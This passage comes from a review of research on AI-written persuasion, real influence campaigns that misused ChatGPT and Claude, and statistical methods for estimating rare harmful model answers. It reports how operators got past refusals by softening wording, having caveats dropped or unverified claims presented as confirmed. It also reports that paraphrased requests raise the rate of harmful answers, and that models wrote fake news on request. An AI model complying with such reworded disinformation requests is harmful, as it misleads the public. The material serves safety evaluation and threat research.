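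These falsehoods may have been a by-product of making more claims. One Llama model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to use fabricated information, but this is a weak test because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A comparison of all the conditions gives better evidence. The total number of claims predicted persuasion well, and once the researchers accounted for it, the number of inaccurate claims did not improve the prediction.

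Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found further evidence that quantity matters. Their AI systems were more persuasive than elite competitive debaters, but the advantage over coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

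People in that study could hardly tell when a persuader was inaccurate. The share of inaccurate claims correlated at only 0.05 with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. A model therefore gains or loses little by lying, and it can always invent more evidence.

### Does truth have an advantage?

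True claims should be easier to defend than false ones, because they should have better evidence behind them and someone defending a falsehood is more likely to contradict themselves. If so, widespread AI persuasion might do less harm, because false arguments would tend to lose. But Jones and Bergen (2024) point out in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* that a deceptive persuader can choose whatever argument works best without being limited by the truth. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) also describes an earlier experiment in which misleading AI explanations persuaded people more than accurate ones.

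Costello and colleagues found no consistent advantage for truth in their averages, but they had recruited only people who were unsure. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that confidence makes a large difference. They asked people two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, and had a model argue for one of the answers. When people initially disagreed with the model, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was arguing for the right answer and 71% if it was arguing for the wrong one.

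The researchers estimate that this gap was about one percentage point for people who were 50% confident in their first answer, but 17 points for those who were 90% confident. Confidence made people much harder to move when they were right, but made less difference when they were wrong. Costello and colleagues had chosen unsure people, which left out those among whom truth would have had the clearest advantage.

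False answers had an advantage only in conversation. When the model stated an answer without arguing for it, people were about as likely to accept a false answer as a true one. Part of the advantage arose because GPT-4o sometimes conceded when it had to be accurate. When Jones, Wong and colleagues excluded the few conversations with concessions, the overall gap fell just short of statistical significance, though the effect of confidence remained.

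In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a quiz. People who worked alone got 70.2% right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right answers and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong ones.

Truthful arguments were clearly more effective relative to the number of answers they could change. They corrected about 41% of the wrong answers (12.2 out of 29.8 percentage points), while deceptive arguments spoiled about 22% of the right ones (15.1 out of 70.2). This is probably because many people knew the right answer and were hard to talk out of it. Deceptive arguments changed more answers in total, but they also had more to change, since only about 30% of answers were wrong to begin with.

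It is less clear whether people learn to distrust a model that misleads them. Liu and colleagues found that Claude's success rate when arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while its success rate for right answers did not fall significantly. Jones, Wong and colleagues found that a model that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had always been right, unless people were told the correct answers. Even with that feedback, people in one experiment followed the unreliable model's advice 61% of the time in their last conversation with it, though they afterwards rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. Liu and colleagues' quiz included trivia, so people may have noticed the model's errors more often.

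### How long the effect lasts, and for whom

Costello and colleagues measured participants' beliefs immediately after the conversation and then corrected the false ones, so nobody knows how long those would have lasted. Experiments on political opinions suggest that much of the effect would fade. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A single conversation shortly before an election could still matter, but a lasting change might need repeated contact.

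Some people were much easier to persuade than others. Costello and colleagues estimated the gap between a person's belief after arguments for a theory and after arguments against it. The gap averaged 39 points in the most persuadable quarter of participants and 17.5 in the least persuadable quarter. People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in both directions, while frequent users of AI were more resistant. Political views and age made no reliable difference.

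All these participants had agreed to take part, usually for money, and those in Costello and colleagues' study also chose the topic. Payment gave people a reason to start a conversation and stay in it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' conversations on political issues lasted a median of 14 minutes, and a propagandist would have to find people willing to argue with a chatbot for that long unpaid. Payment does not seem to have made people careless, since those in Liu and colleagues' quiz lost money when they accepted a wrong answer.

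## Evidence from real influence campaigns

Real campaigns show how operators choose to use a model, how carefully they check its output, and how people respond when they are free to ignore it. Laboratory tests cannot show this, because researchers decide what the model will write and pay people to read it. However, real campaigns offer no controlled comparison, and investigators see only part of what happened.

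### A propaganda site before and after AI

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied DC Weekly, a Russian site that posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. The site offers something close to a controlled comparison because its operators started using a language model part-way through its life. By the time the BBC and Clemson University exposed it in December 2023, it had helped to spread more than a dozen made-up stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated one of them, that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts.

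The site also ran a mass of other news around these stories, which made it look real. Until 20 September 2023, the operators copied this news almost word for word, mostly from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and The Gateway Pundit, a partisan American site. Searches for phrases from the articles published after that found no match, but the articles often had the same facts, quotations and pictures as stories that other outlets had published the same day. One of the first new articles contained a notice that GPT-3 had generated it. Others contained notes generated by the model, explaining, for example, that the text favoured Trump as instructed.

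The operators published some articles with these notes still in them, evidently without reading them first. They were not generating several drafts and keeping the best. They used the model to choose which stories to rewrite, since some of the notes included a score for the source article's importance.

Wack and colleagues analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Daily output after the operators switched to a language model was about 2.4 times its earlier level. The comparison uses the busier months of the earlier period because output had dropped in the two months before the switch. The researchers could not rule out that something else changed at the same time, such as the number of staff. The operators had previously copied articles, which takes seconds, so faster writing is unlikely to explain the increase. The model probably helped more by picking stories and by letting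 the operators use new sources. They could now translate Russian state media, or add the slant they wanted to a Fox News report.

To measure the range of subjects, the researchers used a topic model, a statistical method that estimates what share $p_i$ of an article belongs to each of, in this case, 28 topics. They then calculated the entropy of each article:

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{28} p_i \log p_i$$

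Entropy is zero for an article on a single topic and rises as the mixture of topics becomes more even. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. With natural logarithms and two topics, that is roughly a change from a 92–8 split to an 83–17 split. This average measures how mixed each article was, so it does not by itself support Wack and colleagues' conclusion that the site covered more topics. A site with 28 articles, each on a different single topic, would score zero.

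Their second analysis is easier to interpret. A classifier scored articles from June and October from zero to one on whether they mentioned particular subjects. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime, but fell from 0.57 to 0.39 for US domestic news. Hamas attacked Israel that October, but the scores for guns and crime still rose after the researchers accounted for coverage of Israel and Ukraine. The site's subjects clearly changed, though the operators may not have intended it.

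The researchers then ran a preregistered survey, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting data. They randomly chose ten articles from each period, all about the war in Ukraine so that a change in topics would not affect the result, and analysed answers from 880 Americans. Articles from both periods substantially raised agreement with their main claims. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the site about equally credible in both periods, with a difference of 0.012 on a scale from zero to one (P = 0.513).

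The older articles were copied from other outlets, so the survey in effect compared the model with professional partisan writers. The result agrees with Goldstein and colleagues' finding that GPT-3's propaganda was nearly as persuasive as real propaganda. However, ten articles per period is a small sample. If their persuasiveness varied as much as it did in that experiment, by about seven percentage points, the survey would fail to detect a real difference of six points at least half the time. The model may have made the articles slightly less persuasive, but that would hardly matter to an operator who could publish more than twice as many, if people read the extra articles.

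### What operators ask for

AI companies publish reports on accounts they have banned, describing the operators' prompts as well as their posts. Most of these reports rate an operation's reach on the six-category Breakout Scale. In Category One, content stays within one community on one platform. In Category Three, it has spread to several communities on several platforms, and in Category Four, it has reached mainstream media.

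OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The operators mostly asked in Russian for social media posts in Russian, English and Spanish, and OpenAI mentions no refusals or jailbreaks. One prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts, so the operators seem to have filtered the output very little.

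More than 150,000 people or machines viewed the most popular of the six tweets, and 57 viewed the least popular. The account that posted the most popular tweet had over 600,000 followers, and the account that posted the least popular had 827. OpenAI concludes that the number of followers probably mattered more than the text. Six tweets are too few to prove this, but a 700-fold gap in followers is a far more likely cause than small differences in wording. OpenAI put the operation at the top of Category Three and saw no mainstream outlet pick up its content.

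The same report shows that a refusal can achieve little. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without the model's help. OpenAI found matching hashtags and memes online that its own models did not appear to have made. Hardly anyone saw them. The most popular meme on one site had 108 views, and none of the videos on one YouTube channel had more than four. ChatGPT would have passed a refusal test on this request, but the campaign seems to have failed for other reasons.

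Some requests from influence campaigns give a model little reason to refuse. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese operators who asked a model for comments and comic strips, based on a real newspaper's reporting, about data centres raising electricity prices. They posted these through fake American accounts, mainly deceiving readers about who was speaking. A model that refused such requests would also have to refuse Americans who were really worried about their bills. The model the operators used did refuse to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident.

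Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine influence operations that used Claude.

| Operation | One of Claude's main tasks | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts in Kenya | Batches of 50 tweets | 1 |
| French agency's fake news sites | Writing and slanting articles | 2 |
| Election platform for Malaysia | Building tools to run fake accounts | 2 |
| Iranian opposition network | Imitating a real activist | 2 |
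| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Inventing headlines and stories | 3 |
| Three Iranian state bodies | Planning campaigns and adapting official reports | 3 |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Briefings, target lists and UN testimony | 3 |
| Russian-run radio in the Central African Republic | Scripts and staff management | 4 |
| Russian state-media desks | Articles and broadcast captions | Not given |

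The French agency produced the most text. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 sites, sometimes rewriting one story with opposite political slants for different audiences. Its prompts specified the format, length and number of links, much as an ordinary web publisher's would. Most of the articles drew little visible engagement. Anthropic says it stopped the network before it could build an audience. But the agency set up the sites in mid-2025 and Anthropic's report covers bans from December 2025 onwards, so the network had at least several months to find readers.

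When Claude refused, operators tended to ask for something milder. In the Central African Republic, the operator wanted to name real people as militants so the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources. The Malaysian platform's developers negotiated softer wording after Claude identified a document as political defamation. In one Russian state-media case, Claude marked claims as unverified, but the operator told it to present them as confirmed.

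These operators prompted adversarially by rewording requests or asking the model to drop a caveat, which takes no special skill. Several also asked for text without the usual signs of machine writing. In the Bangladeshi case, a program with "fake news" in its name requested three invented stories at a time and collected at least 300, and Anthropic describes no refusals. This fits the earlier tests in which most models wrote election disinformation on request.

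### Where the audience came from

Anthropic found that content reached the most real people when state media distributed it, including by radio and television. These outlets already had audiences, unlike new fake accounts. But the one Telegram post that Anthropic matched exactly to Claude's text for Sputnik Moldova had only about 2,000 views.

Two Russian operations that OpenAI exposed later in 2026 used AI for only part of their work. The first promoted the "International Burke Institute", a supposed community of experts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) found that 34 of 36 sampled articles on the institute's website were copied from other people's work. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts advertising the site, most of which got few views.

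The second ran a front research centre in Latin America. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that they also used it to create fake leaked documents, but that local employees who did not know they worked for Russians apparently produced much of the centre's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level. An operation can therefore reach a large audience with little machine-written text, or almost nobody with thousands of machine-written articles.

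NPR also reports that OpenAI found false stories placed in established news outlets seemed to reach more people than campaigns built on fake accounts. The operators claimed such successes in their own reports, and they have a reason to exaggerate to their superiors.

### What investigators miss

All of these operations got caught, and careless operators are easier to catch. Notes left in DC Weekly's articles helped to date its switch to AI, and an editor who read each article before publishing it would have removed them. Suppose that 80 of 100 operations are careless and 20 are careful, and that investigators find half of the careless ones but only a tenth of the careful ones. They would find 40 careless operations and two careful ones, so careful operations would make up about 5% of the known cases but 20% of the total.

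Successful campaigns can also attract investigators, so the known cases are not necessarily the least effective. A ban can keep an operation small, so low reach at the time of the ban does not show how many people it would have reached if it had continued.

The companies report on their own products and choose which cases to publish. They have reasons to advertise their vigilance and to avoid suggesting that their models changed an election. Anthropic says that its cases are notable and novel rather than typical, so they don't show how often Claude complies with such requests. OpenAI's report on the data centre campaign also covers false claims about OpenAI itself, so the company has a direct interest in that case. Outside evidence can confirm that posts existed and how many views they had, but only the companies can see the prompts.

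Someone who runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) on their own computer leaves no prompts for a company to find. According to the Chinese user's reports, teams in one province had experimented with DeepSeek and Qwen models this way. OpenAI learned of this only because the user asked ChatGPT to edit the reports. If refusals push the most determined operators towards open models, companies will increasingly be reporting on the less determined ones.

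Measures of reach are also flawed. A view may come from a machine or from a person scrolling past. The Malaysian platform let its users choose how many artificial views an account should receive, and someone requested a million for the prime minister's account. People who do read the text may not believe it. None of the company reports measured beliefs before and after exposure, and Wack and colleagues did so only with paid participants.

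### More text, or more influence?

The available evidence mostly suggests that AI has increased the volume of propaganda more than its persuasiveness. DC Weekly published more without becoming measurably more convincing, and the success of the tweets from a single prompt depended largely on who posted them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) says that operators used AI for routine tasks such as research, writing and translation, and that none of this had given them "breakthrough capabilities". Google had not found the resulting content online, perhaps because operators did not use it or because Google could not trace it. The pattern also fits Lohn and Musser's early estimate that a propagandist would need huge numbers of accounts however cheap the text became.

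Others think the main effects are hard to observe. In *Beyond Spam Bots*, Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia (2026) warn that networks of AI-run personas can fake a public consensus. Each persona could adapt to the people it meets, so the personas' agreement would look independent to a reader. They think this threatens how people judge what others believe, even if no single post is very persuasive. They recommend looking for coordination between accounts instead of judging posts one at a time. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence published the work, which does not represent NATO's views.

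The assessment relies heavily on tests of eight models, so it is better evidence of what models can do than of how influence campaigns use them. The operations that companies have documented look much cruder. Kenyan operators ordered tweets in batches of 50, and the Chinese user reported that fewer than 150 of one unit's 50,000 posts had drawn more than 300 shares or comments. But persuasion was not always the aim, and a post that nobody shares can still frighten the person it targets. The same user described flooding dissidents with abuse and false complaints, and claimed that some had become less active or given up.

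Private conversations are even harder to assess. Anthropic links one operation to the People's Mojahedin, an Iranian opposition group. Its operators had Claude analyze about 8,400 of a real activist's Telegram posts, then used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two on the Breakout Scale because it saw little public spread. But the scale measures how widely content spreads, so it would miss most of the effect of a private chat, and in experiments, conversations changed people's opinions more than articles did.

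## Measuring how often one prompt yields a rare harmful answer

An ordinary refusal test samples one answer to each request, which gives little idea of what the model would write on the thousandth attempt. Angell and colleagues tested five fairly small models trained to refuse harmful requests, sampling 10,000 answers from each model to each of 313 such requests. The requests came from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, and none were jailbreaks. The benchmark's judge, a small language model, scores each answer from zero to one for how much it would help someone with bad intentions, and the researchers counted scores of at least 0.75 as harmful. For comparison, they also took each model's greedy answer to each request, generated by always choosing the most probable next token.

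| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful greedy answer to five requests, but across 10,000 sampled attempts it gave at least one harmful answer to about 230. Some of the increase may come from temperature, which was 0 for the greedy answers and 1 for the samples. But the number of requests with a harmful answer kept rising as the researchers drew more samples at temperature 1, so repeated sampling also contributed.

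Two models also swapped places in the ranking. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when the researchers drew few samples, but to more after about 1,000 samples per request. The other three models kept their places. A single greedy answer per request was therefore a fair way to rank these models by safety, but a very poor way to estimate how safe each one was.

Counting requests with at least one harmful answer treats a request that succeeds once in 10,000 tries the same as one that succeeds half the time. An operator might need tens of thousands of drafts to get a harmful answer from the first, but only a handful from the second. To tell them apart, researchers have to estimate each request's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer is harmful.

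### The cost of plain sampling

The obvious way to estimate an elicitation probability $p$ is to generate $n$ answers and divide the number of harmful ones by $n$. The typical error of the result, as a fraction of $p$, is

$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}{p}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

An error of 10% therefore requires $np=100$, or about 100 harmful answers. If $p$ is one in 10,000, that takes a million answers. Repeating this for all 313 requests would take 313 million answers per model, and the judge would have to evaluate every one.

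Even 10,000 answers per request give only rough estimates. If ten of them are harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 5 to 18 in 10,000. If the true rate is one in 10,000, there is a 37% chance of seeing no harmful answers. By the $3/n$ rule, seeing none rules out only rates above about 3 in 10,000.

### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* reduces the number of answers needed by drawing them from a different model that often gives harmful answers, then correcting for the difference between the two models. Angell and colleagues drew answers from a less safe copy of the model they were testing.

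Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the original model gives the answer $x$, and $q(x)$ the probability that the copy gives it. Let $h(x)$ be 1 if the judge counts the answer as harmful and 0 if not. The elicitation probability is the sum of $p(x)$ over all the harmful answers. Multiplying and dividing each term by $q(x)$ leaves the sum unchanged:

$$P(\text{harmful})=\sum_x p(x)\,h(x)=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x)$$

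The last expression is an average over answers from the copy, in which each harmful answer counts with a weight of $p(x)/q(x)$. Researchers can therefore draw $k$ answers from the copy and calculate

$$\hat P=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

The software feeds each finished answer to the original model and multiplies the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens, so the original does not have to write anything. The copy must be able to produce every harmful answer that the original can, or the estimate will leave some out. Angell and colleagues ensured this by blending some of the original's token probabilities into the copy's.

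Suppose that the copy gives harmful answers half the time, and that the original is 5,000 times less likely to give each of them. Every harmful answer then has a weight of 0.0002. Out of 500 answers from the copy, about 250 are harmful, and the estimate is

$$\frac{250\times 0.0002}{500}=0.0001$$

or one in 10,000. The typical error is about 4.5%, and plain sampling would need five million answers to match it.

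In practice, the savings are much smaller because the weights vary. Suppose instead that half of the original's harmful probability lies in an unusual kind of answer that the copy gives only once in 1,000 tries. Those answers have a weight of $0.00005/0.001=0.05$. A run of 500 samples has a 61% chance of containing none of them, and the estimate is then about 0.00005, half the true value. If one appears, it adds $0.05/500=0.0001$, raising the estimate to 0.00015. The estimate is correct on average, but each run is off by about 50% or more.

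Long answers make this worse because an answer's weight is the product of one ratio per token, and small differences between the models accumulate (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*). If each token in a 200-token answer is 5% more likely under the copy, the copy is about 17,000 times as likely as the original to give the whole answer.

Making the copy more unsafe therefore produces more harmful answers but makes the weights less stable. Angell and colleagues compared copies that were unsafe to different degrees on a tenth of the requests, chose the one they expected to give the most stable estimates, and used it for all 313 requests.

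With 1,000 samples from the copy, most estimates agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. It also worked for flattery and hallucination, two faults that appear in answers to innocent questions, though the researchers used only 20 questions for each. The reduction in samples was greater for flattery, which was rarer.

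The evidence that the estimates are accurate covers only rates down to about one in 10,000, because the researchers left out requests for which plain sampling had found no harmful answer. They report an estimate of five in a trillion for Phi-4 on one request. This may be right, but 10,000 plain samples cannot distinguish that rate from one in a million.

### Small changes of wording

More efficient estimation made it practical to test many wordings of the same request. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 of the requests, without trying to make the paraphrases adversarial. The probability of a harmful answer often varied by several orders of magnitude between wordings of the same request. For a request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's probability of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the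 25 paraphrases.

The highest of 25 estimates is likely to be too high, because choosing the maximum favors estimates that chance has inflated (the winner's curse). The researchers checked this on 100 requests by drawing 100 new plain samples for the original wording and 100 for the paraphrase with the highest estimate, so luck in the earlier estimates cannot explain an increase. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% with the paraphrase for Llama-3.1-8B, from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4.

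Some paraphrases softened the request. One, about a dishonest refund, left out the user's admission that it was a trick. A model that helps with the softer version has not clearly failed, so part of the effect may come from changes in meaning. But an inexact paraphrase still serves an operator if the output is usable. The probability for one wording is therefore a poor guide to what a persistent user could get, even one who knows nothing about jailbreaks.

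The researchers also used their estimates to predict the worst case among requests they had not tested. If a share $F(\tau)$ of requests have an elicitation probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new requests exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1-F(\tau)^n$$

For example, if 2% of requests exceed the threshold, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 100 new requests will. Angell and colleagues estimated $F$ from 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases, and the predictions fitted the other 70% well. This was an easy test, because a random split puts paraphrases of almost every request in both groups. Forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues, which cover much larger numbers of unfamiliar prompts, need further assumptions.

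### A trend between two models

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, also used a less safe copy of the original model, Qwen 3 4B, but they replaced the weights with a trend line. At every token, they mixed the two models' scores in a proportion set by $\alpha$, from the copy alone at $\alpha=0$ to the original alone at $\alpha=1$. They measured how often the mixture complied with a harmful request at several values of $\alpha$ where compliance was common enough to count.

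Below a compliance rate of 50%, the logarithm of the rate fell roughly linearly as $\alpha$ rose, so the researchers extended the line to $\alpha=1$, which is the original model. Suppose the mixture complies 10% of the time at $\alpha=0.5$, 1% at 0.6 and 0.1% at 0.7. The rate falls tenfold with each step of 0.1, so the predicted rate for the original model is one in a million, though the lowest measured rate is one in 1,000. If the true slope beyond 0.7 were 10% shallower, the real rate would be twice as high.

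Pernice and Aranguri's headline result comes from a sorting task. They took requests that Qwen had refused 100 times in a row and tested how well each method could separate those it fulfilled at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it never fulfilled. The trend line did as well as plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers. This is weaker evidence about the probabilities themselves, because a method can sort requests well and still get every probability wrong by the same factor.

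The trend line also beat importance sampling, but in that comparison the researchers drew answers directly from the less safe copy. Angell and colleagues had tuned theirs to keep the weights stable, and their version might have done better.

Unlike importance sampling, which is right on average for any suitable copy, the trend-line method is right only if the line stays straight. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that they observed the pattern in one model of four billion parameters and that it may not hold elsewhere. More samples would locate the line more precisely but would not show whether it bends beyond the last measurement. The method's advantage is that it works with any pass-or-fail test, including a test of a whole conversation, so it could be useful for measuring how often a model agrees to argue for a falsehood over several messages.

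### Searching with a graded score

A yes-or-no judge can't show whether a search is getting closer to a harmful answer, because it scores an answer that almost counts as harmful zero, the same as a flat refusal. Dorman and colleagues used graded scores instead. They studied how often a model with eight million parameters that writes simple children's stories produced very hard-to-read text, as scored by a standard readability index based on word and sentence length.

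They made difficult stories more common by sampling from a tilted distribution, in which a story $x$ with readability score $\phi(x)$ has a probability of

$$p_\lambda(x)\propto e^{\lambda\phi(x)}\,p(x)$$

At $\lambda=2.3$, each extra grade of difficulty multiplies a story's normal likelihood, relative to other stories, by ten. To draw from this distribution, the software cuts off an existing story at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It then keeps or rejects the new version according to a rule that favours higher scores. The researchers did this at several values of $\lambda$ and combined the results, using weights to correct for the extra likelihood given to higher-scoring stories.

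Dorman and colleagues used about eight million generations to reach stories with properties that they estimate occur once in a hundred trillion samples. They could not confirm a rate that low by counting, because their largest plain sample had only 4.2 million stories. When they doubled the length of the tilted runs, some of the estimates in the tail changed by nearly 100%. They think those estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude.

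Many of the stories with extreme scores were not difficult prose. One repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times, which the index counted as an extremely long word. A search for convincing misinformation could go wrong in the same way. If a model judge supplied the score, a strong tilt would produce the texts that the judge overrates most, which readers might find absurd.

Yang and colleagues tested methods on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could estimate independently, such as whether certain tokens appear in a text. Dorman and colleagues' method found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000. Yang and colleagues used a form of importance sampling that handled events as rare as one in a billion. In the setting where results were easiest to verify, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events below one in ten million, counting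 the computation needed to prepare the altered copy.

Even so, the estimates were rough. Each used 128 samples from an altered copy of GPT-2, and they were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth in 95% of runs. With that margin of error, a model that answers a billion queries a day and has an estimated failure rate of one in 100 million could fail anywhere from less than once a day to about 160 times. That is still far more informative than a test of 1,000 answers that found no harmful ones, which would be compatible with three million failures a day.

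Underestimates are usually the more dangerous mistake in a safety test, and a method that finds no examples will estimate the probability at zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, showed that the best method can depend on how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. Their method did better than the strongest alternative in most comparisons when both errors counted about equally. When underestimates counted for much more, an older method could do better because it tended to overestimate. They tested only very small models and the probability of single tokens, but the same choice between methods applies to harmful answers. A company deciding whether to release a model might reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

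### One disinformation request

StrongREJECT has a category for disinformation and deception, but Angell and colleagues report results for all 313 requests together. Pernice and Aranguri do not report disinformation separately either, and Dorman and colleagues did not study harmful requests. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) does give a separate result for disinformation, based on one request per model.

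One method uses only the original model, which generates many answers in parallel. The method pauses generation every 16 tokens and groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to become harmful. It then copies answers in the small groups and drops some in the large ones, adjusting the weights so that each group keeps its total probability.

Suppose that 990 of 1,000 unfinished answers look like refusals and ten look promising, and that one in 100 promising answers becomes harmful. The true rate is $0.01\times0.01$, or one in 10,000, so finishing all 1,000 answers would probably produce no harmful ones. If the software instead runs 500 continuations from each kind, each promising one has a weight of $0.01/500=0.00002$. About five of these become harmful, and their weights add up to about 0.0001, which matches the true rate.

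Liu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a disinformation request from a parent who wanted to convince two children of a false health scare about phones and tablets. In 10,000 plain samples, the model gave a harmful answer 2.6% of the time, so about 114 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one. They describe the model as safety-trained, but the version they name is Meta's base model, which lacks that training. The rate may not apply to the version people chat with.

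With 1,024 samples per run, the new method gave an average estimate of 2.2%, and Angell and colleagues' method gave 1.8%. But a rate of 2.6% is not very rare, and plain sampling would have done about as well as the new method on this request, the only disinformation request with a published estimate of this kind. Plain sampling would typically be off by about 0.50 percentage points with the same number of samples, and the new method's estimates varied by 0.52 points between runs. The new method looked more useful for a request about getting high on over-the-counter drugs, which had a rate of 0.25%. Its estimates for that request varied less than half as much as those from plain sampling would have.

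The comparison also put Angell and colleagues' method at a disadvantage. The method used 768 of its 1,024 samples to choose a copy for a single request, while Angell and colleagues had spread the sampling for that choice over 313 requests.

More importantly, a result for one parent's fib is poor evidence of how often a model will write propaganda. In the same category, Liu and colleagues asked Qwen for a fraudulent email to get someone's bank details, which is even less like a false news story. Nobody has yet published an estimate of this kind for a broad set of requests for political or health disinformation.

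### When the judge errs more often than the model

A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 barely changes the measured rate when the model complies half the time. But if the true rate of harmful answers is one in 10,000, the same judge will produce about ten false alarms for every real failure.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give the formula. They use a language model to estimate how often people on Pinterest see content that breaks its rules. If $\theta$ is the true rate, $r$ is the share of real violations that the judge catches and $f$ is the share of harmless items it wrongly flags, the measured rate is

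$$m=r\theta+f(1-\theta)$$

With $\theta=0.0001$, $f=0.001$ and a judge that catches every real failure, $m$ is about 0.0011, or 11 times the true rate. If the judge missed half the real failures, $m$ would fall only to about 0.00105. When failures are rare, avoiding false alarms is therefore much more important than catching every case. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) reports the same problem in AI tools for schools, where a false-alarm rate of 1% was enough to swamp the real failures and overwhelm the reviewers.

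Researchers who know $r$ and $f$ can solve the formula for the true rate:

$$\theta=\frac{m-f}{r-f}$$

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also model the judge's errors, using a small set of human-labelled answers. This works well for common failures. In the example above, however, an error of 0.00001 in $f$ would change the estimate of $\theta$ by 10%, and people would have to label about ten million harmless answers to measure $f$ that precisely.

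Having people read only the answers that the judge flags takes far less work. Out of a million answers, the judge would flag about 1,100, and a few people could find the 100 real failures among them in days. They would miss any failures that the judge had passed, but this would lower the measured rate only by the share of failures the judge misses, so the error stays modest.

False alarms are especially damaging when researchers ask whether a model *ever* fails. If a judge wrongly flags one in 10,000 safe answers, a perfectly safe model that answers each request 10,000 times will appear to give at least one harmful answer to about 63% of requests. Angell and colleagues' judge must have had a lower false-alarm rate on Olmo's answers, since it flagged none of the 10,000 answers for 82% of the requests. If false alarms were equally likely for every request, their rate was at most about two in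 100,000. They may have been more common for the other models, whose answers could be harder to classify. Pernice and Aranguri's sorting task is more vulnerable to false alarms, because a single one in 100,000 answers puts a request in the wrong group.

Judge errors can still distort an estimate made with importance sampling. In the first example above, the copy refuses half the time and the original almost always, so each refusal has a weight of about 2. If the judge mistakes one of those refusals for a harmful answer, the error adds $2/500=0.004$ to an estimate that should be 0.0001. With one false alarm per 1,000 refusals, about 22% of runs would contain at least one and give an estimate at least 40 times too high. Such errors are easy to find, though, because a single flagged answer with a large weight accounts for most of the estimate. Someone should read the flagged answers with the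 largest weights before trusting any such estimate.

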